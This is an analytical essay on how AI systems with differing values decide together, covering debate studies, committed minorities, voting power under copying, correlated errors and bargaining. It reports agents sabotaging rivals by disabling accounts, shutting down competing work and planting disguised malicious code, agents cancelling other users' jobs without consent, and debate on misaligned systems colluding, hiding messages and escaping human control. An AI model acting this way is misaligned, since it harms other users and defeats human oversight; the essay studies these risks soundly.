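If human choices are the standard, Qwen started with the best values but ended slightly further from the standard than the other four models. It also changed its vote most often, largely because it was in the minority more often. A member with better values than the rest of its group tends to be in the minority. Qwen was not unusually likely to concede, since GPT-4.1 mini was more likely to do so in comparable situations.

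Debate may not explain all of the crudeness. Todorov and colleagues compared individual votes with group decisions, and voting alone makes a group more extreme than its members. If five models each independently saved the humans in 75 percent of cases, a simple majority vote would save them in about 90 percent, without any discussion. Comparing the group decisions with a majority vote taken before the debate would separate the two effects. The researchers also decline to call the groups' decisions morally worse, and they note that the human choices came from individuals, who might have chosen differently after a discussion.

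How firmly a model holds its position also depends on how the discussion is organised. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit, chosen because human readers disagreed about them. In the first format, two models gave verdicts at the same time, read each other's reasons and could then revise. GPT changed its verdict in 0.6 to 3.1 percent of the conflicts, compared with 28 to 41 percent for Claude and Gemini.

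In 24.5 percent of the conflicts, Claude and GPT disagreed at first but later agreed. GPT changed its verdict in only 3.1 percent, so at least 87 percent of those agreements must have been on GPT's original verdict. GPT tended to stress personal autonomy and direct communication, while Claude and Gemini stressed empathy. GPT's priorities therefore shaped more of the outcomes, although the experiment did not show that they were better.

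When the models instead spoke in turn, GPT and Gemini followed earlier speakers much more than Claude did. A developer who saw only the first format would have thought that GPT almost never changed its position. A minority that wants to keep its position should therefore prefer to state it before hearing the others, and a designer can arrange this by collecting every verdict before showing any.

### When a few members refuse to move

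Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority, one that holds its position whatever the others say, can change a group's convention even when it is fairly small. In 2018 the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of people agree on a shared name for something, then added members who insisted on a different one. The new name took over once the committed members made up about 25 percent of the group. Ashery and colleagues tested the idea with language models in 2025. *Who Is the Influencer?* reports that they found a committed minority of scripted agents could overturn a convention in the naming game.

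Users of a name lose little by switching to a new one once everyone else has, but people and models may defend their values harder. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) is therefore a more relevant test. In it, 50 copies of a small Llama model discussed four policies for ten rounds. Most agents started with mild or neutral views on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Up to ten agents stayed at 2 throughout and wrote new arguments each round. The others read every opinion and argument, and could move by one point per round.

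The table shows how far the ordinary agents moved toward the fixed agents' position, on average.

| Fixed agents out of 50 | AI safety regulation | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration rules | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

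The ordinary agents began close to 0 on average, so a movement of 2 would mean complete agreement with the minority. On AI safety regulation, six fixed agents, or 12 percent of the group, moved the others from neutral to beyond plain agreement. Larger minorities generally had more influence. The largest minority was 20 percent of the group, so the experiment cannot show whether there is a tipping point at 25 percent.

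On the other three topics, the agents drifted the same way even when nobody was fixed, so the minority was partly pushing them where they were already heading. Berjawi and colleagues never placed the fixed agents at −2, so they could not tell whether a minority can move a group against its own drift. The ordinary agents also had no strong views to defend, and no rival minority held firm. They took up the minority's language more fully than its position, so someone who read only their arguments would have overestimated how far they agreed with it.

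De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a minority's influence lasts after it leaves. They added stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents that supported gender self-identification. After the stubborn agents had won the others over, the researchers removed them, and the remaining agents kept their new position. But the minority in this example was large, at 35 agents, or 41 percent of the combined group. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed opinions only while they were present. The researchers report that for some pairs of opinions, less than 10 percent was enough.

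Their formula shows why the number varies so much. Ordinary agents respond to everyone they see, including the stubborn ones. If there are z stubborn agents for each ordinary one, all on side s (1 or −1), and M is the balance of opinion in the whole group, the group settles where

M = tanh[b(M + h)] + z(s − M)

In the earlier illustration, b = 2 and agents lean weakly, by 0.1, toward the first opinion. If 50 ordinary agents are stuck on the second opinion, the trap disappears once z exceeds about 0.11, so six stubborn supporters of the first opinion can free them. If the group already holds the first opinion, z must exceed about 0.28, so it takes 15 stubborn opponents to turn it. A stubborn minority can turn the group in either direction, but fewer stubborn agents are needed when they support the opinion the others already lean toward.

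If E has the better values and the other systems privately lean its way, a few firm allies could change the position of a majority held together only by conformity. The same effect favours A if the others lean toward less checking. The minority's advantage therefore depends as much on how the other members were trained as on its own firmness.

How long the change lasts is less certain. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, found that average behaviour returned toward its earlier level once committed agents were gone. The formula of De Marzo and colleagues allows for both lasting and temporary change, because a group keeps its new opinion only if the pull of the majority outweighs the members' own leaning. Where that pull is too weak, a minority with better values has to stay in the group to keep its gains, and a group captured by a minority with worse values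 can recover when that minority leaves.

Firmness helps a minority whatever its values. The scripted agents that overturned conventions had no values and repeated one choice as instructed. In the moral debates, Qwen started closest to human choices but changed its position, while Grok started further from them and kept its position most often. Developers could train a system with better values to keep its position until it hears a good reason to change, but a system trained to ignore every reason would be at least as hard to persuade.

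## What changes when members can be copied?

A minority that needs more firm allies may be able to create them by copying its own members, because anyone with enough computing power can run the same AI system many times. Voting theory usually takes the list of voters as given. In a group of AI systems, that list can change quickly, so the rule for who counts as a voter may determine the result before anyone votes.

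### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51. The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, is calculated by considering every order in which the members could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total to 51 or more, and a member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. The largest member is pivotal in four of the six orders, whenever it joins second or third. Each of the others is pivotal in only one, when it joins second and the largest has joined first. Their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The members with 49 votes and 1 vote are equally powerful because neither can win without the largest.

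The Banzhaf index counts coalitions instead of orders. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A member's index is the number of winning coalitions it is critical to, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. The largest bloc is critical to three winning coalitions and the other two blocs to one each, so their indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Any of the three blocs could gain a lot of power by adding one copy that votes with it. If the largest bloc grows from 50 votes to 51, it wins alone and has all the power. If the bloc of 49 grows to 50, or the single member copies itself once, any two blocs can win together and each has a power of 1/3. Giving every copy a vote therefore gives members a reason to race one another to make copies.

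In a large population, a bloc can dominate with well under half the votes. Suppose one developer runs 400 copies that always vote together, the other 600 members vote independently, and a proposal needs 501 votes. The Shapley–Shubik index measures how often the bloc would supply the deciding votes if members joined a coalition in random order. The bloc is decisive if between 101 and 500 of the others join before it, which covers 400 of its 601 possible places in the order. It therefore has about 67 percent of the power with 40 percent of the votes. On the Banzhaf index, it has almost 100 percent. That index treats all coalitions as equally likely, as if each independent member tossed a coin to choose its vote. With 600 tosses, the number of votes in favor nearly always falls between 101 and 500, so the bloc decides the outcome.

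Both indices measure power without considering members' preferences. In the checking example, each of the five systems has an index of 1/5, yet C's ideal point wins because C is the median. Copying a system changes the result by moving the median. If E runs as three copies with a vote each, the median of the seven ideal points is 60 instead of 30. With five copies, E has five of the nine votes and gets 90. Three copies of A would instead lower the result to 20, and five would lower it to 10.

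### Who counts as one voter?

A group could give one vote to each running copy, each model, each developer or each person the systems represent. Suppose developer X runs 600 copies of one model for 100 people, Y runs 300 copies of three models for 300 people, and Z runs 100 copies of one model for 600 people. If each developer's systems vote together and the three groups disagree, X's group wins under one vote per copy, Y's under one vote per model and Z's under one vote per person, while one vote per developer produces a tie.

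| One vote for each | X's votes | Y's votes | Z's votes | Under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 600 | 300 | 100 | X decides alone |
| Model | 1 | 3 | 1 | Y decides alone |
| Developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | Any two can win |
| Person represented | 100 | 300 | 600 | Z decides alone |

One vote per copy favours whoever owns the most computing hardware. One vote per model favours developers that release many versions, and it is hard to say when two versions differ enough to count separately. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, decided some customer complaints differently from Opus 4.7, which might or might not make it a new voter. One vote per developer favours small developers. It would keep a minority from being outvoted by copies, but it would equally protect a small developer with worse values, and a large developer could set up subsidiaries to gain more votes.

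One vote per person favours systems with many users. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes such a rule for human politics, in which every citizen has an AI delegate that votes on each bill according to that citizen's preferences. A system with better values than its users would gain no influence for those values if it voted faithfully. Delegates that ran on the same model might also bring its leanings into the vote, as Habermolt's agents seemed to do when they wrote similar opinions for different people.

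In some places, copies already far outnumber the people behind them. Security researchers found more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). If each agent had one vote, those people would control an average of about 88 votes each.

### Bostrom and Shulman on "voting-clones"

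In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if AI systems had a moral claim to political rights. Such minds could multiply until they vastly outnumbered humans, and ordinary democratic principles would then give them political control, including over welfare payments and property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking of any restriction whether we would accept it for humans in a similar position. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, countries would change their constitutions to keep elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones". For instance, the creator of the copies might have to share its own vote with them. E and two extra copies would then have a third of a vote each, and spending on checking would stay at 30 percent.

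Making copies share the original member's votes removes most of the reward for copying, but not always all of it. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) examines members that split a fixed number of votes between two identities. If three members have two votes each and a proposal needs all six, each member has a third of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index. If one of them splits in two, there are four members with a veto, and the two halves together hold half the power. If a proposal needs only five votes, the same split cuts the member's power from a third to a sixth. Splitting in two can at most double a member's power on either this index or the Banzhaf index. Identities that always vote together still pass and block the same proposals as before, so the extra power benefits the member only if the group divides rewards according to power.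 Copies could also gain if each had an equal chance to make the proposal, as members do in Baron and Ferejohn's model.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that once minds that reliably support any cause can be mass-produced, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. It adds that copies from illegal mass production might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, to weaken the incentive to make them. Both options have drawbacks, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*. One vote per copy would require a severe limit on legal copying, though people who could afford copies would probably want them for other reasons. Unrestricted copying without votes would leave a huge majority with no say.

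A rule about copies also has to specify when a copy becomes a separate voter, because a copy that has worked for a different user for a year may no longer agree with its creator. A developer could also get around the rule by building many slightly different systems with the same aims.

Copying could protect a minority as well as overwhelm it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans, once outnumbered, might be safer if most digital minds wanted to uphold the rules that protect them. That protection would depend on whoever gave those minds their values.

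### One party posing as many

Any limit on votes per party requires a way to tell the parties apart. In what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having equal resources. A trusted agency that certifies identities can prevent them, but it then controls who may vote.

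Some online systems use biometric data or social connections to confirm that each user is a distinct person. These checks do not carry over to AI agents, which have no bodies to scan and cost almost nothing to duplicate. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests that a registry might instead rely on a "fingerprint" of the underlying model, a statement from the operator or a financial deposit, but concludes that no current standard can guarantee that AI voters are distinct. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a legal entity with a verified identity, which would make false identities more expensive. But two honest companies may still run the same model, and an attacker can take over other parties' agents instead of creating its own.

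### Condorcet's case for more voters

Copying might be welcome if more members made a group wiser. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for larger groups in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the modern version of his jury theorem for an odd number of members choosing between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that all members are equally likely to be right, that their chance is better than even, and that they make their errors independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

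For example, suppose three members are each right 70 percent of the time. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a vote among 14 such members would be right 93.8 percent of the time if a coin toss settled ties.

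A narrow majority is much weaker evidence. If those 14 members split 8 to 6, the chance that the majority is right falls to 84.5 percent. A 2 to 0 vote would give the same figure, because only the margin matters under these assumptions. Dissent is also common in groups that judge well. If 20 independent members are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two members vote against it about 61 percent of the time.

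### Why related models add little judgement

Copies do not meet the condition of independence. If three copies always give the same answer and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority is also right 70 percent of the time. For members that share only some of their errors, *Odds Law* (2026) uses a standard formula to compare a group with a smaller number of independent voters:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

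Let r be the average correlation between members' errors, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the members always err together. However many members join, the group is equivalent to at most 1/r independent voters. If r is 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to only about ten independent voters.

In practice, repeating one model adds almost nothing to a committee's accuracy. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated the correlation between the tendencies behind the votes, which is generally higher than the correlation between the errors. The median was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model, and the average was about 0.6 for open models from different families. By Li and Hai's formula,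 if members are each right 80 percent of the time and the correlation between them is 0.6, even a committee of unlimited size would choose wrongly about 14 percent of the time.

Three other papers directly measured how correlated errors were. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models how the two sentences in each pair were logically related and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates.

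| Group | Members | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's models, from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Estimates from different small models | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Kohli's group of nine models was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Keeping only the best model from each developer did not help. Some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on a separate test with fixed answers, the nine models were also worth only about two independent votes. Panels of ten people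 were worth four to six, by a rougher estimate.

Better models may share more of their mistakes. The three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested came from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was still right slightly less often than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so independence does not fully make up for lower accuracy.

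A group cannot reliably detect shared errors from the answers alone. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had agents report on documents and combined their reports as if each were new evidence. With one report, the estimated range contained the true value 94 percent of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, this fell to 26 percent, because the repetition made the range far too narrow. When a program compared the reports to find duplicates, its results depended strongly on their wording and barely on whether they shared a source.

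A dissenter with different training or evidence may add more information than a hundred more copies of a model in the majority, even though it has only one vote. The majority may also discount that information, since models tend to give more weight to answers from similar models.

None of this shows that a majority has better values, even if its members are independent. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. If A, B and C vote for 20 percent, the vote shows what they want, and the votes of a thousand copies of A would show only what A wants. If "correct" means closer to an outside standard, the theorem requires members to choose the closer option more often than not. When a minority has better values, most members tend to choose the worse option on the questions that divide them. Three independent members that each choose the better option 30 percent of the time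 will produce a majority for it only 21.6 percent of the time, and a larger group would do worse.

### How AI systems differ from legislators

Legislators can keep their reasons to themselves, but others can read much of what AI systems write as they reason. Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to inspect an AI system's motives. This would help whoever writes the proposals see the least that each member would accept, which would favour majorities wherever they control the agenda. A minority would gain if it could prove that it was refusing on principle and not sabotaging the talks. That proof would depend on how reliable the inspection is, since written reasoning can leave out a system's real motive.

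AI systems may also be able to make promises that they cannot break. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement, which could make either minority rights or tyranny permanent. They think AI will help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them. A minority could use treaty bots to trade votes across issues without fear of betrayal, or to secure a veto that the majority could not later abolish, as the US Senate majority abolished the filibuster on nominations. But A, B and C could also bind themselves to vote together forever. Minorities in Congress gained most when the majority was divided, so binding commitments favour the majority unless the minority obtains its guarantees before a coalition forms.

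AI systems do not have to win re-election. This mostly helps majorities, because it removes one of their reasons for restraint. It also gives a minority some freedom, because it can compromise without risking the kind of seat losses the Liberal Democrats suffered in 2015. Users and developers can still replace a system they dislike, so it may face pressure to please them. Simulated legislatures are of little use for studying that pressure, because their agents have almost nothing at stake.

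A developer can change a system's values overnight, while a party usually has to persuade its legislators or wait to replace them. A small minority that runs on one model is especially fragile, because the model's developer can turn it into another supporter of the majority. A majority made of copies is also exposed, because one update could move every copy to the other side. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved version of a system approve or veto later changes to its values, which would protect bad values as well as good ones. They also warn that an attacker could experiment on one copy to find a weakness and then exploit it in all the others. Similarly, a minority that found an argument that persuades one copy might win over 600 copies with it.

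## What if there is no vote, only bargaining backed by resources?

A vote settles a matter only if the losers accept the result or someone can make them accept it. A system that controlled its own computing power or money could reject the result, withhold those resources and act alone, and the others would have to offer it something to prevent that. The terms would then depend on how well each side would do without a deal. Extra copies of a system would not improve its terms unless they brought resources of their own.

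### Nash's solution

Economists call the payoffs that each party gets if talks fail the disagreement point. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked which deal two parties should reach, given their disagreement point and the deals open to them. He set four requirements:

- No other deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Parties in identical positions get equal payoffs.
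- Measuring one party's payoffs on a different scale does not change the deal.
- Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen does not change it either.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. The parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains:

(u − a)(v − b)

Here u and v are the two parties' payoffs from the deal, and a and b are their payoffs without one.

These requirements describe a reasonable settlement, but real parties may not reach it. In 1982, however, the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that self-interested bargaining can lead to nearly the same settlement. In his model, two parties take turns proposing how to split a prize, which shrinks to a fraction d of its size after each refusal. The first proposer gets 1/(1 + d) and the other party gets the rest. If d is 0.9, they get about 53 and 47 percent, and the less the prize shrinks with each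 refusal, the closer the split gets to Nash's equal one. AI systems that exchange offers in seconds should therefore come close to Nash's solution if they reason well. People often don't come close to it, and experiments have found no consistent support for any one bargaining model.

### A worked example

Suppose a majority and a minority share two data centres with different equipment. The majority values full use of the first centre at 10 and of the second at 1. The minority values the first at 1 and the second at 10. Both groups value use of half a centre at half the value of full use.

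If they vote on each centre, the majority takes both and gets 11, while the minority gets 0. Suppose instead that there is no vote, and the majority owns 80 percent of the machines in each centre. If each side uses its own machines, the majority gets 80 percent of 11, or 8.8, and the minority gets 2.2. But if each side takes all of the centre it cares about most, both get 10.

That swap is also Nash's solution. The majority gains 1.2 and the minority gains 7.8, and no other deal gives a larger product of the two gains. The table shows what happens when the minority owns a different share of each centre.

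| Minority's share | Majority alone | Minority alone | Majority after Nash's deal | Minority after Nash's deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| 5% | 10.45 | 0.55 | 10.70 | 3.03 |
| 10% | 9.90 | 1.10 | 10.40 | 6.05 |
| 20% | 8.80 | 2.20 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 5.50 | 10 | 10 |

A minority with 5 or 10 percent of the machines gets 5.5 times what it would get alone. Once it owns about 17 percent, it gets the whole second centre. With no machines it gets nothing, because it has nothing to withhold or trade. It also gets nothing if the majority can call a binding vote whenever talks fail, since the disagreement point is then 11 and 0 whoever owns the machines. Some voting rules, such as quadratic and storable votes, are designed to produce a similar exchange within a vote.

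The swap works because the two sides have different priorities. If the minority also valued the first centre at 10 and the second at 1, but wanted to use them for something else, no deal could make both sides better off than 8.8 and 2.2. E's bargaining position therefore depends both on what E owns and on whether the other systems care about something that matters less to E.

Most AI systems today run on company-owned machines. If such a system refused a deal, its operator could shut it down or retrain it, so the operator determines the system's disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails.

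### Moral trade

Philosophers call such exchanges moral trade when the parties make them because of their moral views. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies advanced AI's potential effects on the long-term future, considers moral trade the most likely route to a very good future if only a minority ever comes to hold the right values. In one of its examples, most people want a pleasant human civilisation in the Milky Way, and a small group wants to fill the universe with as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the small group gets the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want.

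Such a deal needs a majority that is easy to satisfy. If both sides always want more resources and have different uses for them, there is much less to gain. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that two such parties with equal resources can at best double what they would get alone. In the data centre example, equal owners go from 5.5 to 10, close to that limit. Similar views can also make trade harder. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

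A majority can also prevent trade by banning what a minority wants, which leaves the minority's resources of little use to it. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelics, which someone who valued only pleasure might see as a ban on the best goods money can buy.

### How much can a few well-motivated members achieve?

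If trade is possible, very few members with better values might be enough for a good outcome. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this with three kinds of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use as much of the universe as possible for the right ends, and "rivals" want the same resources for incompatible ends. "Easygoers", who are far more common, care mostly about nearby resources. When space is auctioned, the easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the other two groups split the distant ones at low prices. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

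Suppose one powerholder in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 powerholders will probably contain neither, and on average it achieves about 1 percent of the possible value. The average rises to 9 percent with 1,000 powerholders and 43 percent with 10,000, then levels off at 50 percent, after which adding members only makes the result more predictable.

More powerholders also bring more risk if one of them could destroy everything. When the model includes rare "destroyers", adding powerholders beyond roughly 10,000 does harm. Across several such models, Forethought suggests an optimum of 10,000 to a million powerholders, but it calls some of the inputs wild guesses and thinks the true optimum is probably higher. The estimate of how common bodhisattvas are ranges from one person in four to one in a million.

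The model also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people. Ten thousand copies of one AI system would count as roughly one powerholder, so a large population of AI systems could still contain no member with better values. A few such members would achieve little if more than a tenth of the population were rivals.

Members who bargain with their own resources might still cooperate on something that all of them value slightly. In an example from *Moral public goods are a big deal*, each of a million people owns a galaxy and values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everyone shares. Acting alone, each would make copies. If they all funded the shared good instead, each would get a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much to them, making them a thousand times better off. With fewer than a thousand people, the agreement would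 not be worthwhile.

Each person would do best if everyone else contributed to the shared good and they did not. Governments solve this problem by taxing people, but Forethought finds it surprisingly hard to solve by voluntary contract, even with very advanced AI. A system might change its values so that it no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute. The shared good may also be worthless by an outside standard. A minority with better values gains from this kind of cooperation only if the others already share some of those values.

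### Competition for a human's choice

All of these arguments depend on some member having good values. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) proved that a person can sometimes get good results even when none of the systems has good values. In their example, a doctor consults several AI advisers, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every adviser aims both to help the patient recover and to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. If each treatment has one sponsor and the biases are equally strong, they cancel out, and the average of the advisers' goals matches the doctor's.

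More generally, let u be the user's payoff from an action in a given state of the world, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the payoffs of the k advisers. The theorem requires weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that, for every action and every state,

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

If some mixture of the advisers' goals comes within ε of the user's, the theorem guarantees that her expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

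In the proof, one adviser hypothetically switches to behaving exactly as an aligned adviser would. The user could then ignore the others and do at least as well as with an aligned adviser. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by changing its behaviour alone, so none would gain from this switch. A mixture of the advisers' payoffs closely follows the user's, so the switch cannot raise her payoff by more than 2ε. She must therefore already be doing nearly as well as she would with an aligned adviser.

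The guarantee depends on several further assumptions:

- The human makes the final choice, and the advisers affect the world only through what they tell her.
- The advisers all have the same information and commit to a way of answering before she consults them.
- She knows how each adviser will answer and responds in the best possible way.
- An aligned adviser could lead her to the best action, and she would act the same way whichever adviser did so.
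- Each adviser decides for itself. The proof rules out gains from changing course alone, but does not cover advisers that make a binding pact to mislead her.

Collina and colleagues relax some of these conditions. In one version, the user tests every adviser and then consults only the best, and the guarantee needs no assumption about what an aligned adviser could teach her. She must still make the final choice, because that is what advisers compete to influence and what she can withhold. Five systems that set the budget themselves would not have that reason to serve her.

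It is also uncertain how often a good mixture exists. The researchers had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using one prompt, which stood for the human, and then up to 100 rewordings of it, which stood for imperfect AI systems. The best mixture of the rewordings matched the original much better than any single rewording. But every rewording was meant to preserve the original's intent, so their errors probably scattered around it. If leading models share the same bias, no mixture removes it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the approach to many users. It requires, among other conditions, that each provider's goals be roughly a positive mixture of its users' goals. A company that profits by misleading its users might not meet that condition.

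### Threats and fights

Under Nash's solution, a party gains by lowering the payoff the other side would get without a deal. Suppose the majority that owns 80 percent of the machines can threaten to do something the minority finds terrible, without lowering its own payoff, so that the minority's payoff without a deal falls from 2.2 to −12. Nash's solution then gives the minority only half of the second centre. The majority gets 10.5 and the minority gets 5, even though the majority never carries out the threat.

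*Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of someone who threatens to mistreat animals to extract money from a person who cares about them. A minority with better values may be especially vulnerable to such threats, because it cares about things that others can easily damage and may be unwilling to make threats in return. If the parties do carry out some threats, the harm could outweigh the benefits of trade, particularly on moral views on which bad outcomes matter more than good ones. Forethought therefore thinks it is worth sacrificing a lot to prevent such threats, but is not sure that all the parties would agree to a legal system that prevented them.

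A strong party may also prefer a fight to an even bargain. If the majority has a 95 percent chance of seizing both data centres and loses nothing by trying, a fight is worth 10.45 to it on average, more than the 10 it gets from the swap. The two sides can still make a deal, but on the terms in the table for a minority with 5 percent of the machines, which give the minority 3.03. Even this deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win, or if the minority expects the majority to attack later anyway. Promises that AI systems cannot break would solve only the second of these problems.

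Agents with incompatible tasks have already sabotaged one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which several agents had to convert the same software, each into a different programming language, and did not at first know about one another. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and planted malicious code disguised as someone else's. Some agents, however, explained their goals and coordinated.

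A minority may also lose its share of resources over time. According to the strategy-stealing argument, a group with most of the resources can keep its share by copying its rivals' methods. If humans and aligned systems held 99 percent, they could divide into 99 parts, each copying a misaligned rival that held 1 percent. A misaligned majority could keep its share in the same way, and its members could also work together to shut down a small aligned rival. Copying fails when only one side is vulnerable. For example, an AI system could threaten to kill people, who might have no comparable threat to make in return.

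### Would misaligned systems combine?

Some people hope to control powerful AI systems by playing them off against each other. Systems that do not share human goals probably do not share one another's either, so each might report the others for a reward. Writers on AI safety forums disagree about whether this would work.

Sceptics point out that powerful parties that hate each other often still exploit weaker ones together. They compare humanity to a tribe that tries to set two colonial powers against each other. The powers talk to each other far more often than to the tribe, so they discover its plan and strike a better bargain between themselves. AI systems might inspect each other's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals. People who could not verify the successor's goals would be unable to take part.

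The best reply is that this story assumes every system is completely misaligned. If many are partly aligned, they share a concern for people, while the goals of misaligned systems differ widely. The partly aligned systems would therefore form the natural coalition, and the others would unite only in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. Defenders of this view add that colonial powers fought one another constantly, and that some Native American peoples fared much better than others, probably in part because of the allies they chose.

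The sceptics answer that colonised peoples rarely ended up better off, however cleverly they chose. A coalition formed out of necessity can also win before it breaks up. And misaligned systems may share at least one aim: escaping human control.

Many AI agents now have memories, and some, like those that METR investigated, can message one another. The objection that AI services have no chance to conspire, because they handle each request separately and remember nothing afterwards, therefore applies only to some systems.

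The case for a natural coalition seems weakest where it assumes that partly aligned systems would act well together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, such as willingness to accept human correction. Partly aligned systems might also differ in how they care about people.

If the misaligned systems did combine, whether they included the aligned minority would again depend on its resources. They would have reason to include it if they needed its cooperation, but would leave it out if they could take what it had. Similarly, a proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's model offers nothing to members whose votes it does not need.

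### When separate agents waste what they share

The payoffs of 8.8 and 2.2 assume that both sides use their machines efficiently when they act alone. If acting alone wasted half of everything, the swap would still be Nash's solution, and both sides would have more reason to agree to it. But agents that manage a shared resource badly may also be bad at reaching an agreement that would help them.

In all four settings that Paliskara and colleagues tested, separate agents did worse than one common agent. In the setting with a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved less than half as much as a single agent even when they could message one another, and only 7 percent of the best possible value when they could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Runs in which agents cancelled other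 users' jobs without consent usually scored higher in total, so someone who sees only the total could mistake taking others' resources for good management.

A group can also ignore one member by accident. In another setting, agents for 4, 8 or 16 people placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The agent that completed the order was almost always sent the request, but it received the message before acting in only 47 to 67 percent of cases.

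Simple changes to the procedure helped. When the researchers reran orders in which Opus 5 teams had ignored the request, 46 percent succeeded with no change, and 73 percent succeeded when the software stopped agents from completing an order until they had read their messages. In the computing experiment, teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the single agent when they were given a leader that had no jobs of its own and ranked everyone's jobs by value.

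In the experiments, agents acting separately did worse than a single agent, but this does not show that AI systems with different values should hand their resources to one agent. The single agent in these tests had no stake in the outcome and served every user. If A ran the two data centres for everyone, it might waste less than the five systems would separately, but E would have no resources left to withhold.

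## Which decision rules would help better values without arming worse ones?

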